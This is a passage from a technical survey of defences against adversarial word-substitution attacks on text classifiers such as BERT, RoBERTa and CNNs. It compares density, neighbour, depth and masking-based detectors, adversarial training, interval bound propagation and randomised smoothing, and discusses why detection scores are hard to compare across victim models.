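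| Property of the vectors | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large component shared by all vectors | Shrinks the differences | No effect | No effect |
| One number that varies far more than the rest | Dominates | Dominates | No effect in exact arithmetic |
| Directions with almost no variation | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Magnifies small errors |

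Yoo and colleagues measured the variation by computing 20 covariance matrices, one for each label in four datasets, for each of two victim models. The smallest variances along any direction were around 10⁻¹², a standard deviation of one millionth. An error of 0.001 in the mean along such a direction would add (0.001)²/10⁻¹² = 1,000,000 to d², which should be about 768 for a typical clean vector of 768 numbers.

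That calculation describes a worst case. When a developer estimates a mean from samples, the error is smaller in directions where the samples vary less, so an error of 0.001 is very unlikely in a direction where the standard deviation is one millionth. Rounding errors are a more realistic danger, because computers usually store these vectors with about seven significant digits.

The experiments give better evidence of real distortion. On IMDb under TextFooler, Yoo and colleagues also tried ordinary PCA, which does little more than discard the directions with the least variation. This raised the share of adversarial examples caught from 80.5% to 94.7% for RoBERTa and from 86.3% to 89.5% for BERT. The discarded directions must therefore have harmed the Gaussian score, especially for RoBERTa. Switching to kernel PCA added 3.8 percentage points for RoBERTa and 6.8 for BERT.

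It is still a conjecture that pretraining causes the distortion. Layer normalisation could account for the smallest variance by itself. Before it applies its learned scale g and shift b, it makes the numbers at each position sum to zero, so its output z always satisfies

Σᵢ (zᵢ − bᵢ)/gᵢ = 0

This fixes one weighted sum of the 768 numbers, so the corresponding direction has no variance apart from rounding. An untrained transformer would have the same flat direction. A CNN can have flat directions too, for example if one of its filters never responds to any text. Comparing covariance matrices for a CNN, an untrained transformer and a fine-tuned RoBERTa would show how much pretraining contributes, but Yoo and colleagues measured only fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa.

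### Comparing a text with its nearest neighbours

Other detectors use the training texts closest to the input instead of a Gaussian. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) tested two of them on attacks against BERT.

The first uses local intrinsic dimension (LID), which researchers had already used to detect adversarial images. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances from a text to its k nearest neighbours in order, the estimate is

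LID = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Suppose that k is 4. A text inside a cloud might have neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a LID of 1.7. A text outside the cloud might have no close neighbours and four at similar distances, such as 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, which gives a LID of 12.5. Doubling all the distances leaves LID unchanged, so the overall scale of a layer's vectors doesn't affect it. Local outlier factor, a standard statistical method, adjusts for scale by comparing the density around a point with the density around the point's neighbours. A text in a naturally sparse region therefore doesn't look suspicious just because its neighbours are far away.

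Liu and colleagues computed LID in each of BERT's 12 layers, using the vector at the start marker. They trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum with a threshold, to distinguish clean texts from adversarial ones using these 12 values. A CNN with a single convolutional layer would provide far fewer values.

Their second detector, MDRE, measures the Euclidean distance from a text to the closest training text for which the victim predicts the same label. It does this separately in the vectors of four pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART, and combines the four distances with a logistic regression. The idea is that a text that has just crossed into the wrong label's region will be far from the training texts that belong there.

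The table gives per cent accuracy under a genetic word-substitution attack, on balanced sets where guessing would score 50%. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs that the classifier labels as agreeing, contradicting or neither.

| Detector | IMDb | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model score | 49.7 | 47.1 |
| DISP | 77.1 | 61.4 |
| FGWS | 79.6 | 61.3 |
| LID | 84.1 | 58.5 |
| MDRE | 75.6 | 63.2 |

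LID was the best detector on IMDb but was worse than DISP and FGWS on MultiNLI, while the reverse was true of MDRE. LID and MDRE had an advantage over FGWS because Liu and colleagues trained them on adversarial examples from the same attack used to test them. They did much better on IMDb reviews that an attack had rephrased by translating them into another language and back, where LID scored 90.9% and MDRE 95.1%.

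On IMDb with word substitutions, combining four models hardly helped MDRE. BERT's distances alone gave 75.4%, RoBERTa's 66.5% and XLNet's 59.6%. Every example had been made to fool BERT, so RoBERTa's lower figure doesn't show that its vectors are unsuitable for the method. A fair comparison would attack RoBERTa and measure distances in its own vectors.

### Data depth

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Gaussian score with halfspace-mass depth, which measures how deep inside a cloud of training vectors a point lies. The detector splits the vector space in two with a random flat boundary, many times over, and each time records the share of training vectors on the same side as the input. The depth is the average share, and a low depth is suspicious.

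The detector draws 10,000 random directions. It projects 32 training vectors onto each direction and places a boundary somewhere in the middle half of their range. For example, if 24 of the 32 vectors fall on one side, a new text on that side gets 0.75 for this direction and a new text on the other side gets 0.25.

The method doesn't invert a covariance matrix or assume a Gaussian shape. No single direction can add more than 1/10,000 to the average, however far out the text lies, whereas a direction in which the data barely vary can dominate a Mahalanobis distance. An outlier dimension, which varies far more than the others, could still affect the average because it would influence most of the random projections.

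Colombo and colleagues tested the detector on BERT and RoBERTa, using three datasets and nine attacks, some of which misspell words. The next table gives the averages in per cent. The last column is the share of clean texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of adversarial examples.

| Victim | Detector | Input | AUC | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gaussian score | Last-layer vector | 88.8 | 49.7 |
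| | Gaussian score | Logits | 90.1 | 32.3 |
| | Depth | Last-layer vector | 92.0 | 32.1 |
| | Depth | Logits | 91.9 | 35.8 |
| RoBERTa | Gaussian score | Last-layer vector | 89.9 | 44.1 |
| | Gaussian score | Logits | 90.0 | 31.9 |
| | Depth | Last-layer vector | 93.4 | 29.0 |
| | Depth | Logits | 92.8 | 32.1 |

Depth works slightly better for RoBERTa than for BERT, but it still wrongly flags 29% of clean texts when it catches 90% of adversarial examples. That would be too many for most uses. On IMDb, drawing a different random sample of clean texts changed the false positive rate by more than 30 percentage points for two of the attacks.

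The rows for logits are the most informative for a comparison with small classifiers, because CNNs and LSTMs also produce logits and this version of the detector would run on them unchanged. These datasets have two or four labels, so a logit vector has only two or four numbers. The Gaussian score does at least as well with them as with all 768 numbers of the last layer, and it flags far fewer clean texts. Much of the information needed for detection is therefore already in the logits.

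Colombo and colleagues conclude that depth improves on the state of the art, but their Gaussian baseline seems to leave out RDE's two improvements. The two groups' benchmarks overlap, so this conclusion can be roughly checked. The table gives AUC averaged over IMDb, AG's News and SST-2. The averages for Yoo and colleagues are calculated from their published scores.

| Victim and attack | Gaussian score (Yoo) | Gaussian score (Colombo) | Depth | RDE |
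|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TextFooler | 89.3 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| BERT, PWWS | 87.6 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| BERT, BAE | 87.8 | 87.5 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| RoBERTa, PWWS | 89.4 | 89.5 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| RoBERTa, BAE | 87.5 | 87.5 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The two sets of Gaussian scores differ by no more than half a point, so the experiments are closely comparable. RDE scores 0.3 to 1.1 points higher than depth in every row. Depth may still be more convenient, because it needs neither kernel PCA nor a search for the most compact subset.

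Colombo and colleagues also point out that an attacker can't compute gradients of the depth score, but this gives little protection against black-box attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler, which don't use gradients. Their paper leaves attacks on the detector to future work.

### Which layers separate clean from adversarial text

Most of these detectors read only the last layer. To see whether earlier layers would help, Colombo and colleagues measured how far apart clean and adversarial texts were in every layer. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The separation was greatest in the last few layers, and IMDb had the greatest separation of the datasets. The best single layer varied between datasets, so they suggest combining several layers.

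This comparison can mislead because the Wasserstein distance here is computed from Euclidean distances. A layer whose vectors are larger overall will therefore show a larger separation even if the clouds overlap just as much. Measuring each layer's AUC would avoid this problem.

The result is still plausible. An attack succeeds only if it changes the predicted label, and fine-tuning arranges texts by label in the last layers. A replaced word may change the representations in the early layers only slightly, as any synonym would, but a successful attack must move the text's representation in the last layer across a decision boundary.

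Results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning largely determines where adversarial examples lie. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT again from a different random start, and the new copy correctly labelled 70.0% of the IMDb word-substitution examples that had fooled the first. RoBERTa correctly labelled 87.1%. Most of the examples therefore exploited details of one fine-tuned copy rather than a weakness in pretrained BERT, so a developer should refit a density detector after every round of fine-tuning, even if the architecture stays the same.

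### Attention subnetworks

A transformer also has attention heads, which a CNN doesn't. BERT base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total, and each head computes its own set of attention weights. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) look for the heads that BERT needs for its prediction on a particular text.

Their method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It keeps BERT's weights fixed and adjusts the gates for ten rounds so that the predicted label becomes more certain. It then keeps the heads whose gates have risen to at least 80% of the highest gate and switches the others off. Usually only 20 to 40 of the 144 heads remain. If the remaining heads no longer give the original label, the method lowers the cut-off and repeats the selection.

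The detector, AdvNet, uses 161 numbers from this procedure:

- The gates provide 144 numbers, one for each head.
- The method then reverses the middle four layers, switching active heads off and inactive heads on. Four numbers describe the resulting prediction and whether it matches the original.
- Extra output layers, trained on top of each of the first 11 layers, predict a label from the altered network. Their predictions, together with counts of agreements and changes, provide 13 numbers.

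Biju and colleagues expected the reversal to change the prediction more often for adversarial texts, because an attack relies on the exact settings of the network it was made for. A small convolutional network takes the 161 numbers as input and classifies the text as adversarial or not.

In tests on BERT with ten tasks and 11 types of attack, AdvNet was right about 80% to 90% of the time. On average, it scored 7.45 points higher than the best of DISP, FGWS and NWS on each task. The comparison favours AdvNet because it was trained on examples of the same attacks. Some of the attacks misspell or delete words, which FGWS was not designed to detect. One attack replaces words with antonyms, so some of the "adversarial" texts differ in meaning from the originals, which can change the correct label.

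The gates alone may be a weak signal. When Biju and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, texts with different predicted labels formed clearly separate groups, but clean and adversarial texts separated only weakly. The three sets of features worked best together. In their experiments, AdvNet also became more accurate as the victim model grew, the opposite of what one would expect if detection generally failed on large models.

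AdvNet can't run on a CNN or LSTM without attention heads, so in this case moving to pretrained models creates a new way to detect attacks. It is demanding to run, because it has to solve a small optimisation problem for every input and needs access to the victim model's weights.

### Sharpness and sensitivity to masking

Two other detectors measure how unstable the classifier is around the input. The sharpness detector, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, searches for the small change to the input's vectors that most increases the classifier's loss, which here measures how poorly its output fits the label it predicted. A steep rise suggests that the text is adversarial.

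Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure instability in the text vector instead. The AAAI conference accepted their work for 2026. GPS has four steps:

1. Rank the words by the size of the loss gradient at their tokens.
2. Mask each of the top 20 words in turn, and compute the text vector again by averaging the last-layer vectors of all tokens.
3. Record the cosine distance between the original vector and each masked version.
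4. Give the distances and the gradient sizes, in the original word order, to a small LSTM that reads in both directions and has learned to recognise adversarial texts.

The two victim models were RoBERTa base and DeBERTa-V3 base. Masking a word moved the text vector by an average of 0.014 in clean texts and 0.028 in adversarial ones, across three datasets, three attacks and both models. These values may be small partly because of anisotropy, though averaging over a whole text would also reduce the effect of one word.

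Tuck and Verma conclude that altered words are unusually sensitive to masking. But when they masked randomly chosen words, the averages were almost unchanged, at 0.013 and 0.026. In a long review, most randomly chosen words are ones the attack did not alter. The text vector of an adversarial example therefore seems less stable whichever words are masked.

Choosing words by gradient nevertheless made detection much better. For TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with news items, accuracy was 88.7% with gradients and 77.5% with random words. Part of this gain may come from the gradient sizes, which GPS also passes to its LSTM, while the random version passes a constant. These sizes shrink as the classifier's confidence rises, so low confidence may help GPS detect attacks, as it may in TextDefense. Running GPS on the masking distances alone would separate this effect from that of choosing better words.

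The table gives accuracy in per cent for TextFooler attacks. TextShield combines four LSTMs that read different gradient-based scores. Tuck and Verma reimplemented it because no official code was available.

| Dataset | Victim | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | RoBERTa | 88.7 | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| | DeBERTa | 88.4 | 88.3 | 83.2 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 91.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
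| | DeBERTa | 85.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 89.9 | 84.9 | 91.2 |
| | DeBERTa | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.1 |

No detector is best in every setting. BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT, was harder to detect than the other attack. On IMDb, GPS scored 84.5% against it for RoBERTa and 75.5% for DeBERTa, while the sharpness detector scored 87.3% and 79.7%. Averaged over both attacks and all three datasets, the sharpness detector was slightly better than GPS for RoBERTa (88.2% against 87.2%) and slightly worse for DeBERTa (83.9% against 85.4%).

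Tuck and Verma also tested direct transfer between their two victim models. F1 fell from 88.6% to 82.7% when they trained GPS on RoBERTa and tested it on DeBERTa, and rose from 85.2% to 88.0% in the other direction. They attribute the difference to richer representations in DeBERTa, but examples made for RoBERTa were easier to detect with or without transfer. The sharpness detector lost 6.7 to 7.7 points in either direction, probably because its fixed threshold suited only one model's loss values.

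Changing the attack could lower detection performance more than changing the victim model. GPS trained on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had an F1 of 94.3% on that attack but only 64.9% on BERT-Attack.

Sharpness and masking sensitivity don't strictly require a pretrained model. A developer could compute both for a CNN, which has gradients and a text vector, using the unknown-word vector in place of the mask. Max-pooling might make the masking signal less smooth, since masking many of the words would leave the highest scores unchanged. GPS uses only two numbers per word, so it would suit the missing transfer test, which would train a detector on attacks against a CNN and test it on attacks against RoBERTa.

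## Robust training and certified guarantees built on word vectors

A developer can also change the victim classifier so that synonyms have less effect on its predictions. Some methods only make attacks succeed less often. Others produce a certificate, a proof that no allowed substitution can change the predicted label of a given text. Many of these proofs follow the calculation through the classifier layer by layer, so they depend on its architecture more than a detector that only queries the classifier does.

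### Giving synonyms the same code

Synonym encoding gives a word and all its synonyms one shared code before the text reaches the classifier. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input, so any classifier will make the same prediction.

The weakness is that near-synonyms form chains, and to protect every link the encoding must merge the whole chain, even if the words at its ends have opposite meanings. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested this on a vocabulary of 50,000 words with up to eight neighbours each. A single group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A developer could split this group, but replacing a word from one part with a word from another would change the input again.

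The encoding could also be applied to RoBERTa's input by replacing each word with a representative of its group before tokenising. That would probably discard many of the distinctions between words that RoBERTa learned in pretraining.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Creating them by word substitution is slow, because it requires running an attack on the training texts. Training in the embedding space avoids the search by altering the word or token vectors directly:

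1. Add a small random change δ to the vectors x of a training text.
2. Use the gradient to adjust δ so that the classifier's loss rises.
3. If δ exceeds a size limit, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the classifier's weights to lower the loss on both x and x + δ.

The altered vectors usually don't belong to any real word. The procedure is the same for a CNN's word vectors and RoBERTa's token vectors.

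In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of training on a version of BERT that they call BERT-small. The table shows attack success in per cent, averaged over four attacks (TextFooler, BAE, PSO and A2T), and lower is better. A2T picks words by gradient and replaces them with synonyms, while A2T-MLM takes the replacements from a masked language model. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, without attacking the classifier.

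| Training | Attack success, IMDb | Attack success, short reviews | Clean accuracy, IMDb | Training minutes, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.8 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 79 |
| Substitutions by A2T | 59.5 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 1,601 |
| Substitutions by A2T-MLM | 49.2 | 57.2 | 92.7 | 1,494 |
| Substitutions by BERT-Attack | 52.6 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 1,495 |
| Embedding space | 66.2 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 158 |
| Back-translation | 41.6 | 56.5 | 93.4 | 211 |

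Training on word substitutions lowered the average attack success rate in all six comparisons, by 4 to 15 points, so adversarial training helps a pretrained model. It reduced clean accuracy on IMDb by less than one point but took about 20 times as long as standard training. Attack success rates remained high, and Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, judge the gains from adversarial training alone to be "quite limited".

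Embedding-space training only doubled the training time and slightly improved clean accuracy, but its protection was uneven. On IMDb, A2T's success rate fell from 59.5% to 43.0%, while TextFooler's rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. This may be partly because the size of δ was limited to only 0.003, and the vector of a real synonym is probably much further away. Altinisik and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues (2021) in which this kind of training worked better without a limit.

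In Altinisik and colleagues' IMDb experiments, back-translation gave better protection than training on word substitutions, in about a seventh of the time. These results don't support their conclusion that training on word substitutions is essential.

Tests against known attacks can also overstate robustness. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a small character-level CNN on adversarial examples with up to three typing errors. It classified 74.9% of SST passages correctly under the attack used in training, but when they tried every allowed combination of errors, only 25.8% of passages always kept the correct label. The gap was much smaller for a word-level CNN tested with synonym substitutions, which scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% when they tried every combination.

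Trying every combination of word substitutions is feasible only for short texts with few changes. Jia and colleagues calculate that the median IMDb review has 10³¹ possible versions if an attacker may replace any word with a similar one.

### How interval bound propagation works

Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers all these versions at once. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the vectors of the word and its allowed synonyms. These ranges define a box that contains all the vectors. IBP then computes lower and upper bounds for every value in each later layer. It certifies the prediction if the correct label's score stays above all others even in the worst case these bounds allow.

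An invented example uses vectors of two numbers for "smart", "clever" and "bright". Both coordinates range from 1 to 2, so the box also contains points such as (2, 2) that belong to no word. The linear layer computes

h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2

To find the lowest value of h₁, IBP takes the low end of x₁, which has a positive weight, and the high end of x₂, which has a negative one. This gives 1 − 2 = −1. The highest value of h₁ is 2 − 1 = 1, while h₂ ranges from 0 to 2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns h₁ and h₂ into r₁ and r₂. The classifier labels the text positive if the score s = r₂ − r₁ + 0.75 is above zero.

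| Input | x₁ | x₂ | r₁ | r₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smart | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| clever | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| bright | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Box | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | −0.25 to 2.75 |

All three words give a positive label, but IBP can't certify it because the range it computes for s includes negative values. The lowest value in that range requires r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0 together, and no point in the box produces both. IBP includes this value because it treats r₁ and r₂ as independent, although both depend on the same vector. If the constant in s were 1.5 instead of 0.75, the lowest value would be 0.5 and IBP would certify the label.

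Training can tighten the bounds. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss that IBP calculates, and gradually enlarged the boxes during training. They also passed each GloVe vector through a trainable layer before drawing the box, so that the classifier could learn to place synonyms close together. Without this layer, their CNN's certified accuracy (the share of texts it labels correctly with a certificate) never exceeded 52.2% on development data.

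### Results on small classifiers

With this training, the CNN of Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDb, compared with 0.1% after standard training. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so nearly all the reviews it still classified correctly under attack were also certified. Their LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 63.0%. They suggest that IBP may be looser for recurrent networks because errors in the bounds can grow over the many steps of the calculation.

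In deciding whether one sentence implies another, a small model with attention reached 72.4% certified accuracy, almost matching the 72.7% of a model without attention that sums the word vectors. A single round of attention is therefore not enough to make IBP fail.

Certification took little computing time but reduced accuracy. Training took two to four times as long per pass through the data, and certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over 3 hours for the genetic attack. The CNN's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. It reached only 86% even on its training data, and making it deeper or wider didn't solve the problem.

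Huang and colleagues used a shallow CNN and limited the number of substitutions. They started from a shape whose corners represent single substitutions, scaled up to allow for several, which is tighter than a box. On SST, with up to three synonym substitutions per passage, clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.7%, while the share of passages that kept the correct label under every allowed substitution rose from 69.8% to 76.5%. Adjusting the word vectors to place synonyms close together let IBP certify up to 33.2% more examples. Huang and colleagues warned that the bounds would probably loosen in deeper networks.

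### Why the bounds loosen in a transformer

A convolutional layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. In RoBERTa base, each of the 12 heads compares vectors of 768/12 = 64 numbers. If every number in two such vectors lies between 0.9 and 1.1, each product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide. Attention normally adds the 64 products and divides by √64, which gives a score between 6.48 and 9.68.

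The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, makes this uncertainty worse. If two positions both have scores in this range, the weight on either one could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. The two weights must add up to 100%, but simple interval bounds allow both to be 96% at once. The model then multiplies these uncertain weights by uncertain vectors, which widens the ranges again.

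During certification, layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation known only to lie within a range. If the lower end of that range is close to zero, the result could be very large. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed this division from their models in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), with little effect on clean accuracy. They could do so because they trained the models from scratch. RoBERTa was pretrained with the division, so a developer who removed it would have to retrain the model.

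Subword tokens cause a different problem. A box needs one vector for each synonym at the same position, but in RoBERTa a synonym may take more tokens than the original word and shift the rest of the text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) therefore describes existing IBP methods as inapplicable to subword models. A developer could allow only synonyms with the same number of tokens as the original word, but the certificate would then cover fewer attacks.

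### Certifying transformers with one to three layers

Shi and colleagues reduced the loss of information by expressing each bound as a linear function of the input instead of a fixed number. In the example with "smart", "clever" and "bright", h₁ lies between −1 and 1, where the ReLU never rises above the straight line (h₁ + 1)/2. Since h₂ is never negative, r₂ equals h₂. Therefore

s ≥ h₂ − (h₁ + 1)/2 + 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.75

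The right-hand side is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals 0.25. Linear bounds thus certify the positive label that IBP could not.

The transformers Shi and colleagues used had one to three layers and 256 numbers per position. By a rough count, three such layers have 1.6 million weights, compared with about 87 million in RoBERTa base outside its token embedding table. For each word in a sentence, Shi and colleagues calculated how far its vector could provably move without changing the label. They also searched the vocabulary for the closest word that changed the label. The table gives average distances for ten Yelp reviews.

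| Layers | Certified distance, IBP | Certified distance, linear bounds | Closest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column hardly changes, so the deeper models are not noticeably easier to fool by replacing one word, and only the proofs become weaker. Adding a second layer shrinks IBP's certified distance by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third shrinks it by a further factor of about 310. The distance from linear bounds shrinks by factors of 3.2 and 2.1. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

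These figures may understate what IBP can do, because the transformers were not trained to tighten the bounds. The CNN of Jia and colleagues also had almost no certified accuracy without such training. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT and got no usable result, which it attributes to bounds that grow exponentially with depth.

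Work on tighter bounds has continued. In 2022, *Are Transformers More Robust?* listed only two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers, both for sentiment classification. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improved the linear bounds for softmax and tested them on a transformer trained on SST-2. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds the exact worst case for a weighted sum of attention weights when each score has its own range, so it excludes impossible cases such as two weights of 96%. It describes transformers as harder to verify than feedforward networks and notes that further progress requires information lost earlier in the analysis, such as how the scores vary together. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also targets BERT-style encoders and lists protection against synonym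 substitution as an application.

### Randomised smoothing

SAFER, from Ye and colleagues, avoids these problems by treating the classifier as a black box. Like RS&V, it replaces words at random many times and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions, but it returns the winning label and derives a guarantee from the vote. The replacements happen before tokenising, so the number of tokens in each word doesn't matter.

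Each word has a list of up to 100 possible replacements. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym whose list is nearly the same, the random versions of the text will be nearly the same too. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its list that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. No combination of synonyms can then change a label's share of the vote by more than

q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

and SAFER certifies the text if the correct label leads every other label by more than 2q. Suppose that three words have overlaps of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, and all the others have an overlap of 1. Then q = 0.188, and with two possible labels the correct one needs more than 68.8% of the vote.

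Long texts could easily make certification impossible. If a text had 200 words, each with an overlap of 0.99, q would be 0.87, and no majority would be large enough for a certificate. Certificates for IMDb reviews must therefore rely on many words having an overlap of exactly 1. The overlap is 1 for words without synonyms and for words in chains of no more than 100 words, because all the words in such a chain share one list. For these words, SAFER protects against substitutions as completely as synonym encoding does.

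The table gives certified accuracy on IMDb, in per cent, when the attacker may replace every word.

| Method | Classifier | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (Jia) | CNN | 79.7 |
| IBP (Huang) | CNN | 78.7 |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.2 |
| SAFER | Character-level CNN | 82.0 |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.4 |

The guarantee therefore transfers to a pretrained model and is stronger there than on a CNN. It also required little retraining, since Ye and colleagues trained only BERT's top layer on randomly altered texts. Smoothing lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by at most about 4 points, because undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 91% and the smoothed model's certified accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy.

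The length of the replacement lists strongly affects both clean and certified accuracy. With lists of 20 words, the CNN had 88.5% clean accuracy but only 65.6% certified accuracy. With lists of 1,000 words, both were below 68%, because the random replacements strayed too far from the original meaning. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. The paper's own method, CISS, reached certified accuracies of 76.5% on IMDb and 90.6% on Yelp.

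Certified accuracies from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on which synonyms the attacker may use. The IBP training of Jia and colleagues gave 74.2% on IMDb with their own synonym lists and 79.7% with those of Ye and colleagues. SAFER's certificates also do not cover words outside its synonym list, which an attack such as BAE can use. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9% of the texts, and IBP certified 14.0% or less.

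Smoothing takes far more computation on a pretrained model than on a CNN. The classifier must label 2,500 random versions of each text to estimate a share of the vote with a standard error of no more than one percentage point. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for BERT, certifying one news item would take about 9 seconds. The guarantee is also statistical, with a small chance of error that the developer sets in advance, for example 1%.

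Recent work on larger models also uses smoothing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because it works with any model, and derives a bound that closely resembles SAFER's. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to synonym attacks on large language models. It filters the input by clustering and calculates its guarantee on the filtered text. *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths by random deletion instead of replacement, and can adapt the deletion rate.

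## Why detection scores against different classifiers are hard to compare

An attack builds its adversarial examples by querying the victim classifier, so replacing a CNN with RoBERTa also changes the test set. A detector's score can therefore rise or fall even though the detector has not changed.

### The victim determines which texts enter the test

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each dataset. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over five attacks. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attacks flipped.

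| Dataset | Victim | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Correct texts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | CNN | 92.1 | 36.8 | 60 |
| | BERT | 94.9 | 65.2 | 31 |
| | RoBERTa | 93.5 | 72.2 | 23 |
| IMDb | CNN | 87.2 | 5.7 | 93 |
| | BERT | 91.9 | 14.6 | 84 |
| | RoBERTa | 94.2 | 22.3 | 76 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 69.5 | 4.2 | 94 |
| | BERT | 76.7 | 15.5 | 80 |
| | RoBERTa | 74.7 | 26.0 | 65 |

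On film reviews, accuracy under attack collapses for all three classifiers, so the adversarial examples for the CNN and RoBERTa come largely from the same reviews. On news items, PWWS flipped roughly 550 classifications for the CNN but only 148 for RoBERTa, so the attack on RoBERTa failed on at least 402 (73%) of the items flipped for the CNN. The two detection scores on news therefore differ in both the classifier and the kind of item, because the CNN's score is based on typical items and RoBERTa's on the few where it is weak.

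The smaller set also makes the score less certain. If a detector catches 80% of 148 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is as large as many of the published differences between victim classifiers.

### Which clean and altered texts count

Yoo and colleagues point out that researchers rarely discuss how they build their test sets, and describe two designs. Researchers can attack one group of texts and take clean texts from another, which lets them choose the ratio of clean to adversarial texts. They can also use the same group for both, but then the ratio depends on the attack's success rate and the classifier's accuracy unless they correct for it. The main studies use different designs. One of them, *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022), tested detectors on BERT, RoBERTa and a small recurrent network.

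| Study | Victims in detection tests | Clean and adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | CNN, LSTM, RoBERTa | Same group, balanced by repeated resampling |
| Wang and colleagues | CNN, BERT, RoBERTa | Not stated for F1 |
| Yoo and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | Results for both designs |
| Zhang and colleagues | CNN, LSTM, BERT, ALBERT | 500 of each |
| Yin and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, two-way LSTM | Separate groups, equal numbers |

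Only two of these studies test both a CNN and RoBERTa, and one of them doesn't state which texts it used to calculate F1. It is therefore unclear whether an imbalance between clean and adversarial texts lowered RoBERTa's F1 on news items.

Balancing doesn't remove every difference. A random sample of clean texts includes some that the victim misclassifies. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, the CNN misclassified 14.0% of the IMDb test reviews and RoBERTa misclassified 6.6%. Replacing a few words in such a review may correct the label, and a detector that compares predictions will count that change as a sign of an attack. A less accurate classifier may therefore cause more false alarms. To keep these within a set limit, the developer must choose a stricter threshold, which misses more attacks.

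All these studies leave out failed attacks, in which the attacker altered a text without changing the classifier's prediction. Yoo and colleagues suggest that including them would make the test harder and more realistic. It would also affect the classifiers unequally, since PWWS failed on 40% of the news items that Wang and colleagues' CNN had classified correctly and on 84% of those that RoBERTa had.

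### Three ways to measure the same repair

Some studies report restored accuracy, the victim's accuracy on attacked texts after the detector has edited them. This measure favours accurate and robust classifiers. For FGWS on AG's News, the averages of Wang and colleagues support three different conclusions:

- Restored accuracy is 87.4% for RoBERTa and 77.1% for the CNN, so FGWS seems to work better on RoBERTa.
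- The gain over the undefended classifier is 15.2 points for RoBERTa and 40.3 for the CNN, so FGWS seems to work better on the CNN.
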